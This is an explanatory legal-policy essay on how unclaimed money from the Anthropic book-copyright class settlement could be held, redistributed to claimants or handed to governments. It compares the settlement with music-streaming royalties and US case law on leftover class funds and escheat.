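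India is considering a scheme that could need a holding rule on a much larger scale. In December 2025 a government committee proposed that AI developers should be allowed to train on any work they can lawfully access if they pay a compulsory royalty. A single body would collect the royalty and share it among owners. Because developers would not need permission, the royalty could cover the work of people who had never heard of that body. Whether those people had a real right to be paid would depend on how long the body had to hold their money and on its duty to publish what it was holding.

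### Late claims in the Anthropic settlement

The Anthropic settlement has no holding period for unclaimed books, so an owner who missed the claims deadline has to ask the judge for an exception. Class Counsel told the court on 2 September that they would submit the few requests received since the May hearing within two weeks, and that the first payment might change if the judge accepted any. Owners received exactly the amount per book that the lawyers had calculated in September, so the administrator can't have added a significant number of late claims to the first round. The judge could still allow a late owner to share in the second.

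Her ruling on late opt-outs is the nearest guide to how she would treat them. The test is "excusable neglect", meaning a good reason for missing the deadline. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that ten people asked to leave the class after the deadline, and that the judge allowed only the co-authors Esquivel and Castells to do so. Donald Passman's request failed partly because he had asked a publisher about the settlement in April and had a notice stamped as received on 13 May, almost seven weeks before he made his request. The judge added that opt-outs filed months late would undermine the settlement's finality.

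Finality matters more for opt-outs than for late claims. Anthropic paid for certainty about who could still sue, and each late opt-out reduces it. A late claimant has already given up the right to sue, and the claim costs Anthropic nothing. It reduces only the other owners' payments, and a few late books would barely change those.

The other owners do have an interest in an end date. The administrator can't work out a payment until it knows how many books will share the fund, and it can't easily recover money it has already sent. A late claim may also reopen a split that co-owners thought they had settled. These problems grow with each payment, so the best time to accept late claims is before the final one. After the lawyers' fee, the last instalment should provide about $420 million. Paying both rounds to the owners of a thousand late books would take about $3.1 million of that, and no one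 would have to return money already received.

Holding the money for several years would create more work. The judge has ordered an accounting within 21 days after the administrator substantially completes the payments, and Class Counsel do not receive the last 10 percent of their fee until they file it. If the fund stayed open for ten years, as in the Google plan, the court would have to either postpone that accounting until the late 2030s or approve a partial one. The administrator would charge throughout for keeping records, answering letters and filing the fund's tax returns.

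### How many owners a longer wait would find

If the court had held all of the $91 million that will move from unclaimed Anthropic books to claimed ones, owners of claimed books would at first have received about $202 less per book, or 6 percent of the total payment. They would later have received whatever the missing owners did not collect. If owners had come forward for one in ten unclaimed books, the permanent loss would have been about $20 per claimed book, plus the cost of the search.

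The search is harder to justify. If it uses a fraction x of the held money and finds the owners of a fraction r of the books, and each of those owners receives a full share less the cost, they receive r(1 − x) of that money in total. With the 25 percent that the Google plan allowed, and owners found for one book in ten, the Registry would have spent 25 cents of each dollar held to deliver 7.5 cents. It would have had to find the owners of more than one book in three to deliver more than it spent.

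A search is unlikely to be that successful in the Anthropic case, because JND already seems to have had a name and address for most of the unclaimed books. Its notices came back as undeliverable, or never went out, for only 2,346 of the 482,460 listed books. Even if all of those went unclaimed, and so did every book whose owners opted out, that leaves more than 28,000 unclaimed books whose notices were sent and not returned. Some of those letters must have gone to old addresses where someone threw them away, and others to a publisher that no longer held the rights. But a second professional search would often lead back to the same addresses.

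This makes a long hold for every unclaimed book hard to defend, but a smaller hold would cost very little. The 2,346 books without a delivered notice were worth at most $6.9 million over the whole settlement, or about $15 for each claimed book. A better search could matter most for these books. The administrator could also publish a list of all the unclaimed titles, as European collecting societies must, so that relatives, agents and former editors could recognise a name. At 3 percent, $91 million earns about $2.7 million a year in interest, which could pay for a search without reducing any owner's share in the way that Connecticut opposed.

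A short hold would do the most good for missing co-owners of claimed books. The claim form often names the missing person, and the publisher may have a contract, old royalty statements or the address of a literary agent. One or two enquiries could resolve the case, and half a book's payment, about $1,570, would cover the cost.

For either group, holding the money for two or three years would match the Justice Department's suggested wait and the European rule, and it would give an heir time to deal with an estate. Someone other than the claiming owners would also need to run the search. A publisher that would receive its missing author's half when the period ended should not be the only one looking for the author.

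## Sharing unclaimed money among the owners who came forward

When a holding period ends, American courts usually want class members who filed claims to share the unclaimed money before anyone else gets it. The defendant paid to settle the claims of the whole class, and few settlements cover everything that class members lost. A second payment, unlike a gift to charity, brings the claimants closer to full compensation.

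Redistribution doesn't help the missing owners, though, because it gives their money to other people with the same kind of claim. Two federal appeals courts have preferred it to a charitable gift, and the facts of those cases affect how well the courts' reasoning fits lost copyright owners.

### Why the class comes before a charity

Residents of Bryan, Texas, sued Arkema, the owner of a local agrochemicals plant, over arsenic in the air. Arkema settled for $41.4 million. People with cancer or certain other serious conditions shared $23.34 million. Another $6.46 million was for 12,657 people who had been exposed but were not ill, and $2 million of that was for a programme of medical check-ups. Only 329 of them signed up and 46 completed all three rounds, so about $830,000 was left.

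The trial judge gave that money to four local institutions, one of them a scholarship programme that carried Arkema's name. Ralph Klier, who had received $6,500 after developing leukaemia and nerve damage, wanted it to go to the people who were ill. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed with him. In *Klier v. Elf Atochem North America, Inc.* (2011), Judge Patrick Higginbotham reasoned that settlement money belongs to the class, so a court may give it to a third party only when further payments to class members are not feasible. He made an exception for people who had claimed a fixed sum and already received all of it, because more money would be a windfall. A concurring judge ordinarily preferred to refund the money to the defendant.

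The settlement's terms also supported Klier, since they let the administrator ask the judge to move money between groups, and the administrator had done so. Nobody argued for paying the healthy residents, and both sides agreed that it would be uneconomical, although each resident would have received about $66, far more than it costs to send a cheque.

*Klier* is a weaker precedent for missing owners than it first appears, because the healthy residents were not missing. Most had taken cash instead of the check-ups, and money was left over because few people used the programme. Higginbotham could fairly say that one group had not used the money and that the class as a whole had not abandoned it. But he also started from the principle that each class member has a property right in their own claim. On that principle, a missing author's share belongs to that author, and giving it to other authors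 requires a further argument.

The Eighth Circuit, which covers Missouri and six other states, dealt with a case closer to the missing-owner problem. Shareholders had sued over the 1998 merger that created Bank of America and settled for $490 million, of which $333.2 million was for former NationsBank shareholders. About $6.9 million of that remained after the first distribution in 2004, largely because people had not cashed their cheques. A second distribution in 2009 paid out $4.75 million, and $2.44 million remained. Class counsel then asked the judge to close the case, pay them another $98,114 and divide the rest among three St Louis charities. She gave all of the rest to one of them, a legal aid organisation.

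Judge James Loken (2015) reversed the order making the gift in *In re BankAmerica Corporation Securities Litigation*. Class counsel themselves had told the trial judge that a third distribution would cost about $27,000, roughly 1 percent of the leftover money. They also argued that finding people would be difficult after so many years, but the administrator already had a list of everyone who cashed the earlier cheques.

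The two courts differ on how far the parties can decide for themselves where leftover money goes. Higginbotham treated the settlement's terms as decisive, which would allow an agreement to send the money to charity. Loken refused to enforce a clause that let the judge choose charities in the court's "sole discretion", and held that any gift had to meet the appeals court's standards whatever the parties had agreed.

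Judge Diana Murphy dissented, partly because the earlier distributions had gone badly. The second cost $336,611, twelve times the estimate for the third. A fraud involving an accountant who had worked for the administrator also cost the settlement almost $5.9 million, of which it recovered less than $300,000. Her cost figure doesn't justify the gift, because a third distribution at the same price would still have delivered about $2.1 million. The fraud is a better argument, but it supports closing funds quickly rather than giving the money away.

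The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition law, defended the gift in *AAI Commentary on the Court's Latest Restriction on Cy Pres Awards*, noting that the money was less than 0.5 percent of the original settlement and that class members had already received two distributions. But the size of the original settlement doesn't affect whether another payment is worth sending, and the money left was 90 times the estimated cost of distributing it.

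Even in the Eighth Circuit, the rule has exceptions. In 2019, a panel upheld a charitable gift from a settlement with Monsanto although the trial judge had found another distribution feasible, according to an objector's *Rawa v. Monsanto Petition for Rehearing en Banc* (2019).

### Further payments in the Anthropic settlement

Neither decision binds the San Francisco court that oversees the Anthropic settlement, but the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* sets the same order of priority. Owners who collected their payments share the money from expired cheques and failed transfers in an extra round, in proportion to what they already received. The fund pays the cost of this round.

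An owner who let a cheque expire gets nothing from that extra round. But in the bank shareholders' case, Loken suggested that people who had not cashed earlier cheques might be included, because attitudes and finances can change over ten years.

Owners will probably receive another payment before the extra round. Anthropic's last instalment is due around 19 December, and the Authors Guild told members in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* that it expects the administrator to pay owners the remaining 30 percent soon after the money arrives. Owners should therefore receive that balance before the first cheques expire in late February 2027.

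The administrator can keep sending extra rounds of payments until a round would cost more than it delivers. Suppose there are 100,000 payees, half paid by cheque and half electronically. If each cheque costs $2 to send, each transfer costs 20 cents, and working out the shares and preparing tax forms costs $25,000 a round, then a full round would cost $135,000 and a round of electronic payments alone would cost $35,000.

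The number of rounds depends on how much money goes uncollected each time. In an earlier case against Wells Fargo that JND administered, class members cashed 94 percent of the net fund, according to Class Counsel's *Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2025). The table assumes that 6 percent goes uncollected in each round, starting from the whole $1.41 billion net fund.

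| Extra round | Money left | Cost of a full round | Paid to owners | Per claimed book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $84.6 million | $135,000 | $84.5 million | $187.81 |
| Second | $5.07 million | $135,000 | $4.93 million | $10.97 |
| Third | $296,000 | $135,000 | $161,000 | $0.36 |
| Fourth | $9,700 | $135,000 | None | None |

The fourth round fails even if all payments are electronic, so a charity would receive about $9,700 of the $1.41 billion. The actual uncollected share is probably below 6 percent, because large publishers own many of the books and will collect their payments.

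The third round would pass the agreement's test but make little sense for many owners. An author with a half share in one book would get a cheque for 18 cents that cost $2 to send. The test compares the total cost with the total money, so it allows individual payments that cost more to send than they are worth.

The agreement's fallback, paying only the owners who can take electronic transfers, only partly solves the problem. In the example, it would raise the amount delivered in the third round from $161,000 to $261,000, but owners paid by cheque would receive none of it. Many of them would be foreign, because both electronic options, direct deposit and Zelle, require a US bank account.

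Lawyers for another group of shareholders in the Bank of America case proposed a different cut-off, under which only people due at least $100 would get a final payment. In the third Anthropic round, that cut-off would exclude nearly every author and pay only companies with hundreds of titles. Holding fewer rounds would be fairer. The administrator could wait until cheques from both instalments have expired, then share all the uncollected money at once.

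### When only one owner of a book files a claim

Money due to a missing co-owner doesn't go to the whole class. The *Supplemental Brief* sets out a separate procedure for a book that one owner claims and another does not:

1. The person who files must give any contact details they have for the other owners. Leaving them out can lead to denial of the claim.
2. The administrator tells the other owner about the claim. That owner has 70 days, or until the claims deadline if that is later, to file their own.
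3. If they don't file, the administrator sends them a cheque anyway, based on the share that the first claimant reported.
4. If they haven't cashed it after 60 days, the administrator sends more notices and looks for a newer address.
5. If they still haven't cashed it 18 months after final approval, the money goes to the co-owner who filed.

Final approval came on 20 July 2026, so the last step falls in January 2028. On the settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Allocation and Payment Summary Portal* explains that the administrator pays the known claimants first and the remainder once it identifies the missing owner. The two rules are compatible if the administrator holds the money until January 2028, but an heir who reads only the website would not know about the deadline.

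This holding period gives missing co-owners a real chance of payment, and the settlement has no equivalent for unclaimed books. The problem is that afterwards, a publisher that can't produce an author's address stands to receive the author's half, about $1,568 a book over both instalments, even though the publisher is the party most likely to have the address.

Class Counsel justified the rule by pointing to publishing contracts that let a party keep everything it recovers if it pursues an infringement case alone. The comparison is weak because a party that sues alone pays the lawyers and risks losing, whereas a publisher in the Anthropic case only submitted a claim form. Class Counsel did the legal work for the missing author too.

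Sending the money to the whole class would nearly remove the publisher's incentive. Bloomsbury would receive about 3 percent of any forfeited share if it successfully claimed all its titles, and would split that with its authors. Its gain from one missing author would fall from $1,568 to about $25. The co-owner rule makes more sense for two co-authors, because the survivor may know the other's family and is more closely connected to the book than the rest of the class.

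### Mistaken claims by publishers

The co-owner rule relies on what claimants report, and many publishers reported incorrectly. Some claimed 100 percent of the payment for books in print. In September 2026, Writer Beware also collected complaints that publishers had claimed half or all of the payment for books whose rights had gone back to the author. One writer found claims on 16 such books.

The publishers that replied blamed mistakes. The chief executive of Kensington Publishing said there had been a misunderstanding about how to fill out the bulk claim form. Titan Books said it had tried to remove reverted titles from its claim and asked for help finding any it had missed. HarperCollins corrected its claims on reverted books within days. Poor records are a more likely explanation than a scheme, since many unrelated publishers made the same errors and some literary agencies appeared as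 claimants without having filed anything. Some claims on reverted books may also have been valid. According to the Authors Guild, a publisher may be entitled to a share if the rights went back to the author after 10 August 2022, the download date that the settlement uses.

A missing author can still lose the money because of a publisher's mistake. Suppose a novelist took back the rights to a book in 1998 and has since died, but the publisher's database still lists the title. The publisher claims the default half and names the author as the other owner. The estate never answers. The publisher receives half the payment at once and the other half in January 2028, about $3,136 in total for a book it has no rights in.

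Bulk corrections by publishers protect these estates. On 10 September the administrator told claimants that it was changing some publishers' 100 percent claims to the default split, which the publishers said they had intended. Those changes should also restore a share to authors who never filed. But Writer Beware reported in November that claimants had to correct any remaining errors themselves, and that the same errors often reappeared because staff were reviewing each correction by hand. Heirs who don't know about the settlement would not request corrections, and those who know about it may lack the documents they need. One commenter was still trying to get reversion letters from HarperCollins for two of a late father's books because the estate's files did not contain them.

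The administrator could reduce the risk before January 2028 by asking every publisher that stands to receive a missing author's share to certify that it still held the rights on the download date. The administrator could also require a copy of the contract for these books. Class Counsel generally did not require claimants to submit contracts, to encourage claims, which was reasonable when another party to the contract could object.

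### Whether claimants get a windfall

Sharing the unclaimed books' money raises the payment for each claimed book by about $202, to about $3,136. One objection is that the claimants have already received enough. A lawful copy of most of these books would have cost Anthropic far less than $3,000, and Judge Alsup had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. If an owner lost only one sale, the original payment more than covered the loss.

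US copyright law doesn't limit owners to that loss. A court can award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. An owner who receives $3,136 has more than four times the minimum and about 2 percent of the maximum. No one can say that the payment satisfied the claim in full, so the windfall exception in *Klier* doesn't apply. Loken reached a similar conclusion about the bank shareholders, because the two sides had never agreed on how much each share had lost. In any case, the objection based on the price of a book would apply to most of the first payment too, so it gives no special reason to withhold the last $202.

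The other objection is that redistribution favours large owners. Class counsel in the Bank of America case argued that big institutional investors would get most of a third distribution and deserved it less than a charity did. Loken rejected this outright because a judge has no power to take money from class members on the ground that others deserve it more.

In the Anthropic case, every claimed book gains the same amount, however well it sold. If Bloomsbury successfully claimed all its titles, it would keep about $1.4 million of the missing owners' money, after giving authors their half of the $2.8 million total. A writer entitled to half the payment for one book would gain $101. Both would receive about 7 percent more than if owners had claimed every book.

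Although the percentage is equal, the money probably comes mostly from small owners, because large publishers are more likely to claim all their titles. If large publishers held half the listed books and claimed every one, those books would receive about $49 million of the $91 million that moves from unclaimed books to claimed ones. Some of that would reach the publishers' authors, but overall, money would move from small owners to large ones.

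Loken's answer applies once a settlement has given class members a right to the money, but its drafters can choose a different formula at the start. They could, for example, split the $91 million equally among claimants, giving 100,000 claimants $910 each. Small authors would do much better, but companies could collect more than once by filing through several imprints, and payments would no longer depend on how many of each claimant's books Anthropic had copied. A cap on what any one company can receive from unclaimed shares would be simpler, though the administrator would still have to work out which imprints belong to the same company.

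### Unmatched royalties in American music streaming

Music streaming is a much larger test of redistribution, with a long search for owners before the money is shared. Songwriters and music publishers earn a mechanical royalty when a service streams their song, separate from what the performer or record label earns for the recording. Services often couldn't tell who owned the song behind a recording, so they kept the money. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a single collector, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), and let services limit their liability for past use if they handed over what they owed. Twenty services transferred $424,384,787, according to Music Ally's *MLC reveals $424.4m of unmatched US streaming royalties*. Songwriters who had never heard of the MLC lost the chance to seek statutory damages for most of that past use, much as an author who doesn't respond is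 bound by the release in the Anthropic case.

The Act requires the MLC to hold unmatched royalties for at least three years and to publicise them. The MLC then shares what remains among identified copyright owners by market share. Publishers must pass at least half of what they receive to their songwriters. The MLC's *January 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026) says that every song that earned royalties in a given month will get a proportional share of that month's remaining money.

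If a service owed $10 million for one month and the MLC matched $9.5 million of it to owners, each of those owners would receive an extra 5.3 percent. A song that had earned $100,000 would get about $5,263 more, and a song that had earned $19 would get $1 more. Unlike the Anthropic settlement, which pays the same amount for each book, this rule gives a hit song thousands of times as much as an obscure one.

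Critics object that the money will go to the companies that need it least. Bruce Houghton (2026), in *ARTISTS*, warned songwriters to register or see their royalties go to major publishers and artists. Independent writers without a publisher to handle registration probably own a disproportionate share of the unmatched songs. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) also has a conflict of interest, because music publishers hold ten of the fourteen voting seats on its board and large publishers gain when it fails to find an owner. The 2008 Google Books agreement had the same conflict of interest.

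The strongest reply is the MLC's record of finding owners. By February 2026 it had matched and paid out more than $229 million of the older money, nearly 58 percent of a pool that adjustments had reduced to $397 million, according to its *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026). It also goes back over royalties it has collected since 2021, and in 2024 it paid about $132.6 million for streams from the previous three years, according to the newsletter Operating Record. Music Business Worldwide's *The Mechanical Licensing Collective has distributed $3bn+ to songwriters and publishers* put its overall match rate at nearly 92 percent.

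Those results depend a lot on who pays for the search. The Act makes the streaming services cover the MLC's running costs, so a failed search doesn't reduce the money held for owners. In the Anthropic settlement, the cost of searching for the owners of unclaimed books would have to come out of the fund. The MLC's task also suits a long search better. Many of its missing owners are registered, and the difficulty is linking a recording to the right song, a problem that better data can solve years later. For most of the unclaimed Anthropic books, the administrator already had an owner's name and address and had sent a notice there.

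The MLC also waited much longer than it had to. The Act allowed the first market-share payments in January 2023, but the MLC now intends to begin them in early 2027 (The MLC, 2026). It will start with royalties from January 2021 and pay out one month's remaining money each month, with interest. At that pace, the MLC will have held each month's royalties for about six years, twice the legal minimum. A payout in 2023 would have given publishers some money that the MLC has since paid to the songs' actual owners.

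Houghton's article put the coming payout at $424 million in April, which doesn't fit this plan. That figure is what services handed over in 2021, and more than half of it has already reached its owners. The 2027 payments will come from royalties collected since then. *Blackbox Checker*, a tool from Doubly, which helps songwriters claim royalties, puts the unmatched and unclaimed total at $656 million and the first month's share at $6.41 million. At that pace, unregistered songwriters have more time than Houghton's warning implies, though those with songs from early 2021 have only weeks left.

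Songwriters can check some of this themselves. The MLC publishes a dashboard that tracks the unclaimed royalties from 2021 each month, and anyone can search its song database. When the US Copyright Office renewed the MLC's appointment in June 2026, it recommended that the MLC disclose more about its match rates and investments, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation*. Both are relevant to the conflict of interest. Songwriters need the match rates to judge how hard a publisher-led board is looking for them, and the MLC invests the money while it searches for them.

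## Handing unclaimed money to a government

Escheat, the transfer of unclaimed property to a government, usually lets a missing owner claim the money years later, whereas redistribution ends the owner's chance of being paid. The other class members get none of the money, though, and the government can use whatever nobody collects.

Under American law, unclaimed money can go to the US Treasury if it is in a federal court's own account, or to a state under its unclaimed property law if a company, bank or settlement administrator holds it for someone else. Five attorneys general defended the state route when they objected to the Google Books settlement.

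### The federal Treasury

When parties pay money into a federal court, the court keeps it in an account called the registry. If the right to that money is settled but the owner has not claimed it for five years, the court must move it to the Treasury. The owner can still recover it by petitioning the court, notifying the US attorney and proving the claim in full. The U.S. Code's *§ 2042. Withdrawal* (2021) sets no deadline for the petition but does not require anyone to publish a list of owners.

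The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which oversees the Anthropic settlement, follows the same timetable, according to its *Unclaimed Funds Information*. But the Anthropic money isn't in the court's registry. JND, the settlement administrator, keeps it in escrow at a federally insured bank. The federal rules also cover money that "officers" of a court receive, so whether they apply here depends on whether an administrator is an officer.

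The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, took a broad view of that word in *In re Folding Carton Antitrust Litigation* (1984). Carton manufacturers had paid $200 million to settle price-fixing claims, and about $6 million remained in a reserve for late claims and errors. A committee appointed by the trial court, mostly lawyers from the case, wanted to use it for a foundation that would study antitrust law and complex litigation. Six class members and two defendants objected, wanting the money shared among the class or returned to the defendants.

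The appeals court refused all these requests. It held that neither the class members who had claimed nor the defendants had any right to the reserve, because the settlement had already compensated the class and stripped the defendants of their illegal profits. It dismissed the foundation as "carrying coals to Newcastle". It gave late claimants one more year and ordered that the rest go to the Treasury. When the judges denied a rehearing, they explained that the statute covered the money because the committee's members were officers of the court.

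JND is less clearly an officer of the court than the carton committee was. A judge approved JND's appointment, but JND works under a private agreement between the parties, while the committee existed only by court order.

Judge Joel Flaum agreed that the foundation was a mistake but dissented on where the money should go. In his view, the statute lets the United States hold the money for its owners but never own it, so if they never appear, the money will sit in the Treasury indefinitely. But a state can take abandoned property on behalf of its citizens. Flaum would have let each state claim a portion based on how many of the missing class members had their last address there. He admitted the fit was imperfect, since all of a state's citizens would benefit. But he thought sharing the money among the claimants was worse, because it guaranteed that the missing members would get nothing.

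The rest of the money never went to the Treasury. While petitions to the Supreme Court were pending, the parties agreed to give half of it to class members who had already been paid and half to Chicago-area law schools, partly for antitrust research. They told the US Attorney's office in Chicago about the plan several times, and a class lawyer reported that the office had no objection. The government changed its mind only after the class members had received their half.

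In *Houck v. Folding Carton Administration Committee* (1989), the Seventh Circuit held that the United States had lost any interest it had in the money, partly because it was "only a stakeholder" and partly because its lawyers had let the deal go ahead. The court also cancelled the grants to the law schools because they revived the foundation in another form, and told the trial court to find a different charitable use for that half of the money.

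The extra time helped some owners. Late claims and expenses reduced the reserve from about $6 million to $3.6 million, although the opinion doesn't separate the two. Some class members were still collecting more than five years after the original claims deadline of September 1979.

### Which state takes the money

State law requires whoever holds unclaimed money to turn it over to the state. In Texas, property counts as abandoned if, for more than three years, the holder has not known where the owner is and has no record of the owner claiming or using it. The holder must then report it and hand it to the state comptroller, who publishes the owner's name. The owner can claim the money at any time. The state invests the money it holds and keeps the income, even if the owner later claims the money.

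A debt has no physical location, so several states may claim the same one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas v. New Jersey* (1965) concerned $26,461.65 that the Sun Oil Company owed to about 1,730 people, many of whom had never cashed their cheques. Texas argued that it had the closest connection to the debts. New Jersey claimed the money because Sun was incorporated there, and Pennsylvania because it had Sun's main offices. Only one state could take the money, because the court had already held that the Constitution bars two states from taking the same property.

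The court chose a rule that Florida had proposed. A debt belongs to the creditor, so the money goes to the state of the creditor's last known address in the debtor's records. If the records show no address, or if that state has no law for taking unclaimed property, the money goes to the state where the debtor is incorporated. That state must give it up if another state later proves a better claim.

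Some of those addresses would be out of date, but the court expected the errors to cancel out and wanted a rule that states could apply without a lawsuit. Justice Potter Stewart dissented, objecting that the rule sent the money to the state containing "the one place where we know the creditor is not".

In *Delaware v. New York* (1993), the court added the step that a judge must first work out who owes money to whom. Banks and brokers were holding dividends and interest for investors they could not identify or find. New York had taken $360 million of this money from firms that did business there, whatever the investor's address. The court held that the brokers were the debtors, because the companies that issued the securities owed nothing more once they had paid the brokers. Money owed to investors with no known address therefore went to the states where the brokers were incorporated.

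The Anthropic fund raises the same question. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, but the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* limits its obligation to what it pays into the fund. By the reasoning in the brokers' case, once Anthropic has paid, JND is the debtor because it has to pass the money on, and the fallback state is the one where JND is incorporated. Delaware could reply that JND is only an agent and that Anthropic still owes the debt.

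The answer would matter for few of the books, because JND has good addresses. The agreement required it to record the contact details of everyone with an interest in a listed book and to check them against a national change-of-address database. The harder problem is deciding whose address to use. Suppose nobody claimed a novel whose publisher is in New York and whose author last lived in Ohio. Under the default split, each state would take half. If the rights had gone back to the author, all the money should go to Ohio. But without a claim, nobody has had to look at the contract, and neither state's unclaimed property office is set up to settle disputes about who owns a copyright.

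*Texas v. New Jersey* divides unclaimed money among American states and does not mention owners whose last address is abroad. Many state laws let the holder's home state take such owners' money. The heirs of an Italian author would then have to know to search the records of Delaware, or of JND's home state, for a payment from a settlement they may never have heard of. The agreement provided for notices in English, with French added for Canada, so language alone could have kept some foreign owners from claiming.

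In a settlement over photographs or web text, the administrator would have hardly any addresses. If $1 billion of an image settlement went unclaimed and the debtor was a Delaware company, Delaware could take nearly all of it. In a 1972 case over Western Union money orders, the Supreme Court refused to make an exception for this kind of windfall. Western Union did not regularly record the addresses of the people it owed, so the state where it was incorporated stood to receive much more than the others. Owners would also gain little from a searchable list, because the state would not have their names to publish.

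### Texas's claims to settlement money

Texas has tried several times to take custody of unclaimed settlement money. In 1997 a state appeals court applied the Texas law to reverse a gift of leftover money to a third party. Texas later tried in federal court, after Western Union settled claims that it overcharged customers who paid for money transfers by credit card. Under the settlement, the money from any refund cheque left uncashed for 18 months would go back to the company. Texas objected to that clause while the trial judge was considering the settlement. In *Paterson v. State of Texas* (2002), the Fifth Circuit dismissed the state's appeal as premature because no money was unclaimed yet and nobody knew how much would be. The class lawyers had estimated that Texans would leave only $40,000 to $50,000 uncollected. The court added that the class representatives, not the state, spoke for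 the class members.

*In the Matter of Lease Oil Antitrust Litigation* (2009) involved a settlement of claims that oil companies had paid too little for oil at the well. The leftover money included $4,638,283 for people whose last known addresses were in Texas. The trial judge gave all of it, including the Texans' share, to an air quality monitoring project. Texas had known about the plan since at least March 2006 but did not ask to join the case until January 2008. The Fifth Circuit let it join anyway. The judge had put the Texans' money in a separate account, so the delay had done little harm.

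The appeals court rejected the state's main argument, that it could act in the missing owners' place. Texas owed them only the original sum and could keep the investment income, so its interests might conflict with theirs. But the court let Texas take part because the right to that income was the state's own property interest. That right makes escheat worse for owners, and it also gave Texas a reason and a legal right to stop their money from going elsewhere. In the carton case, the federal government's lawyers had shown no such interest until it was too late.

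Texas then won on the merits in *All Plaintiffs v. All Defendants* (2011). By then the leftover money exceeded $10 million, and the Texans' share was more than $4 million. The Fifth Circuit held that the settlement administrator was a "holder" under Texas law because it possessed property that belonged to other people. It also held that Rule 23(e), which requires a judge to approve a class settlement, gives the judge no power to disregard state property law. Otherwise, class members who had been identified would lose a permanent right to their money only because their case was in federal court.

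The decision covered only people whom the administrator had identified and allocated a payment. It also involved settlements that required the parties to ask the judge what to do with leftover money, whereas the Anthropic agreement ranks the options in advance. The lawyers defending the gift pointed out that the judge could move the money into the court's registry. The Fifth Circuit refused to decide whether state law would apply there, which leaves open a possible way around the ruling.

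Three years later, in *Highland Homes Ltd. v. The State of Texas* (2014), the Supreme Court of Texas voted five to four to reject both the Fifth Circuit's conclusion and the 1997 ruling. A homebuilder had agreed to refund money it had deducted from subcontractors' pay. The refund cheques became void after 90 days, and any leftover money would go to the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity. According to the state, $465,557 of the $3.67 million settlement, about 13 percent, was left, even though the subcontractors did not have to file claims.

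Chief Justice Nathan Hecht reasoned that nobody had abandoned this money because the class representatives, acting for the whole class, had claimed it and agreed to the 90-day limit. He compared the missing subcontractors with an owner who tears up a settlement cheque in the hope of winning more business, and argued that the state could not then demand the money.

The comparison is the weakest part of the opinion, because an owner who tears up a cheque knows it exists. According to the law-firm blog Appellate Strategist, Justice John Devine wrote for the four dissenters that the money belonged to the individual subcontractors as soon as the homebuilder had funded the settlement. vLex's *Texas Supreme Court Rejects State's Use Of Unclaimed Property Law To Usurp* adds that the dissenters defined a claim as the right to spend one's own cheque, which the class representative never had. The dissent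 better describes the position of someone who never heard of the payment. The majority answers that representatives have the power to settle for less, or for nothing, so they can also agree to a deadline.

*Highland Homes* settles what the Texas statute means, and federal courts have to follow it on that point. It can't overrule the Fifth Circuit on federal law, including the holding that Rule 23(e) does not displace state property rights. Another state's highest court could therefore interpret its own statute as the dissenters did, and an administrator in the Fifth Circuit would have to comply.

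### When a share becomes the owner's property

These disagreements come down to when part of a fund stops being the class's money and starts to belong to one person. A state can hold property for an owner only if the owner had some right to it. The candidates are the day the judge approves the settlement, the day the administrator accepts a claim, and the day it sends a payment. Each gives a different result for the Anthropic fund:

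| When the share becomes the owner's | Unclaimed book | Uncashed cheque for an accepted claim | Uncashed cheque to a co-owner who never filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the settlement | Owner's property | Owner's property | Owner's property |
| Acceptance of a claim | Not the owner's property | Owner's property | Doubtful |
| Issue of a cheque | Not the owner's property | Owner's property | Owner's property |

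Flaum supported the earliest date. He quoted a 1980 Supreme Court decision, *Boeing Co. v. Van Gemert*, which described silent class members as "at least the equitable owners" of their shares. In that case, however, a court had entered judgment for a fixed sum, and anyone could calculate each member's share. In the Anthropic settlement, an owner's payment depends on how many other owners claim. Owners also had to claim by 30 March 2026, almost four months before final approval, so by approval the owner of an unclaimed book had already lost the right to apply.

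The terms of the Anthropic agreement suggest that a class member gains a right to money only when a claim is accepted. The agreement entitles each class member "with an Approved Claim" to a payment and requires members to file to receive one. On that view, the $91 million that will move from unclaimed books to claimed ones never belonged to the owners of the unclaimed books, and no state can take it on their behalf. Texas conceded in the homebuilder's case that its law would not reach payments that class members had to apply for. The majority thought the distinction made no sense, because people who are hard to identify give up their legal claims like everyone else, but it reached the same result.

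An uncashed cheque is different because JND has already accepted the owner's claim, calculated the amount and sent it to a name and address. Under the agreement, the money is taken back after 90 days and shared among the owners who collected. Hecht's reasoning would treat the owner's right as having that time limit from the start, but under the dissenters' reasoning, the owner already had the property and a deadline in a private agreement can't take it away.

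Under the Texas statute, such a deadline in a contract or court order does not stop property from counting as abandoned. The statute also bars agreements that divide money among "locatable patrons or stockholders" in order to avoid handing it to the state. Sharing uncashed payments among the class members JND can find looks much like that, although a state would have to show that the purpose was to avoid its law.

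The co-owner who never filed a claim is the most interesting case, because JND still identifies them, allocates a sum to them and sends them a cheque. Texas won in 2011 on those facts.

### Whether a state could stop redistribution

States have had early notice of the Anthropic terms, because the agreement gave JND ten days after the settlement was filed to notify the attorney general of every state where class members live. If the San Francisco court followed *Paterson*, an objection at that stage would have failed because no money was unclaimed. A state would have a better chance after late February 2027, when the first uncashed cheques become void, but it would have to act before JND sends the money to the other owners.

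A government's claim to the money would still face obstacles. The Texas cases do not bind the San Francisco court. The appeals court above it, the Ninth Circuit, wrote in 1990 that federal courts have "broad discretionary powers" in distributing unclaimed class action funds. Texas was also opposing gifts to third parties and a refund to the defendant, and it did not object to how the oil settlement divided money among class members. A judge would probably be more reluctant to take money from authors whom the settlement had only partly compensated. In the carton case, the judges sent the reserve to the Treasury only after deciding that the class had been fully compensated.

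Timing would be a problem too. Under a three-year rule like the one in Texas, an uncashed cheque from November 2026 would not count as abandoned until late 2029. JND plans to redistribute that money well before then, and in January 2028 to give a missing co-owner's share to the owner who filed. A state would have to persuade the judge to freeze the money or hand it over early.

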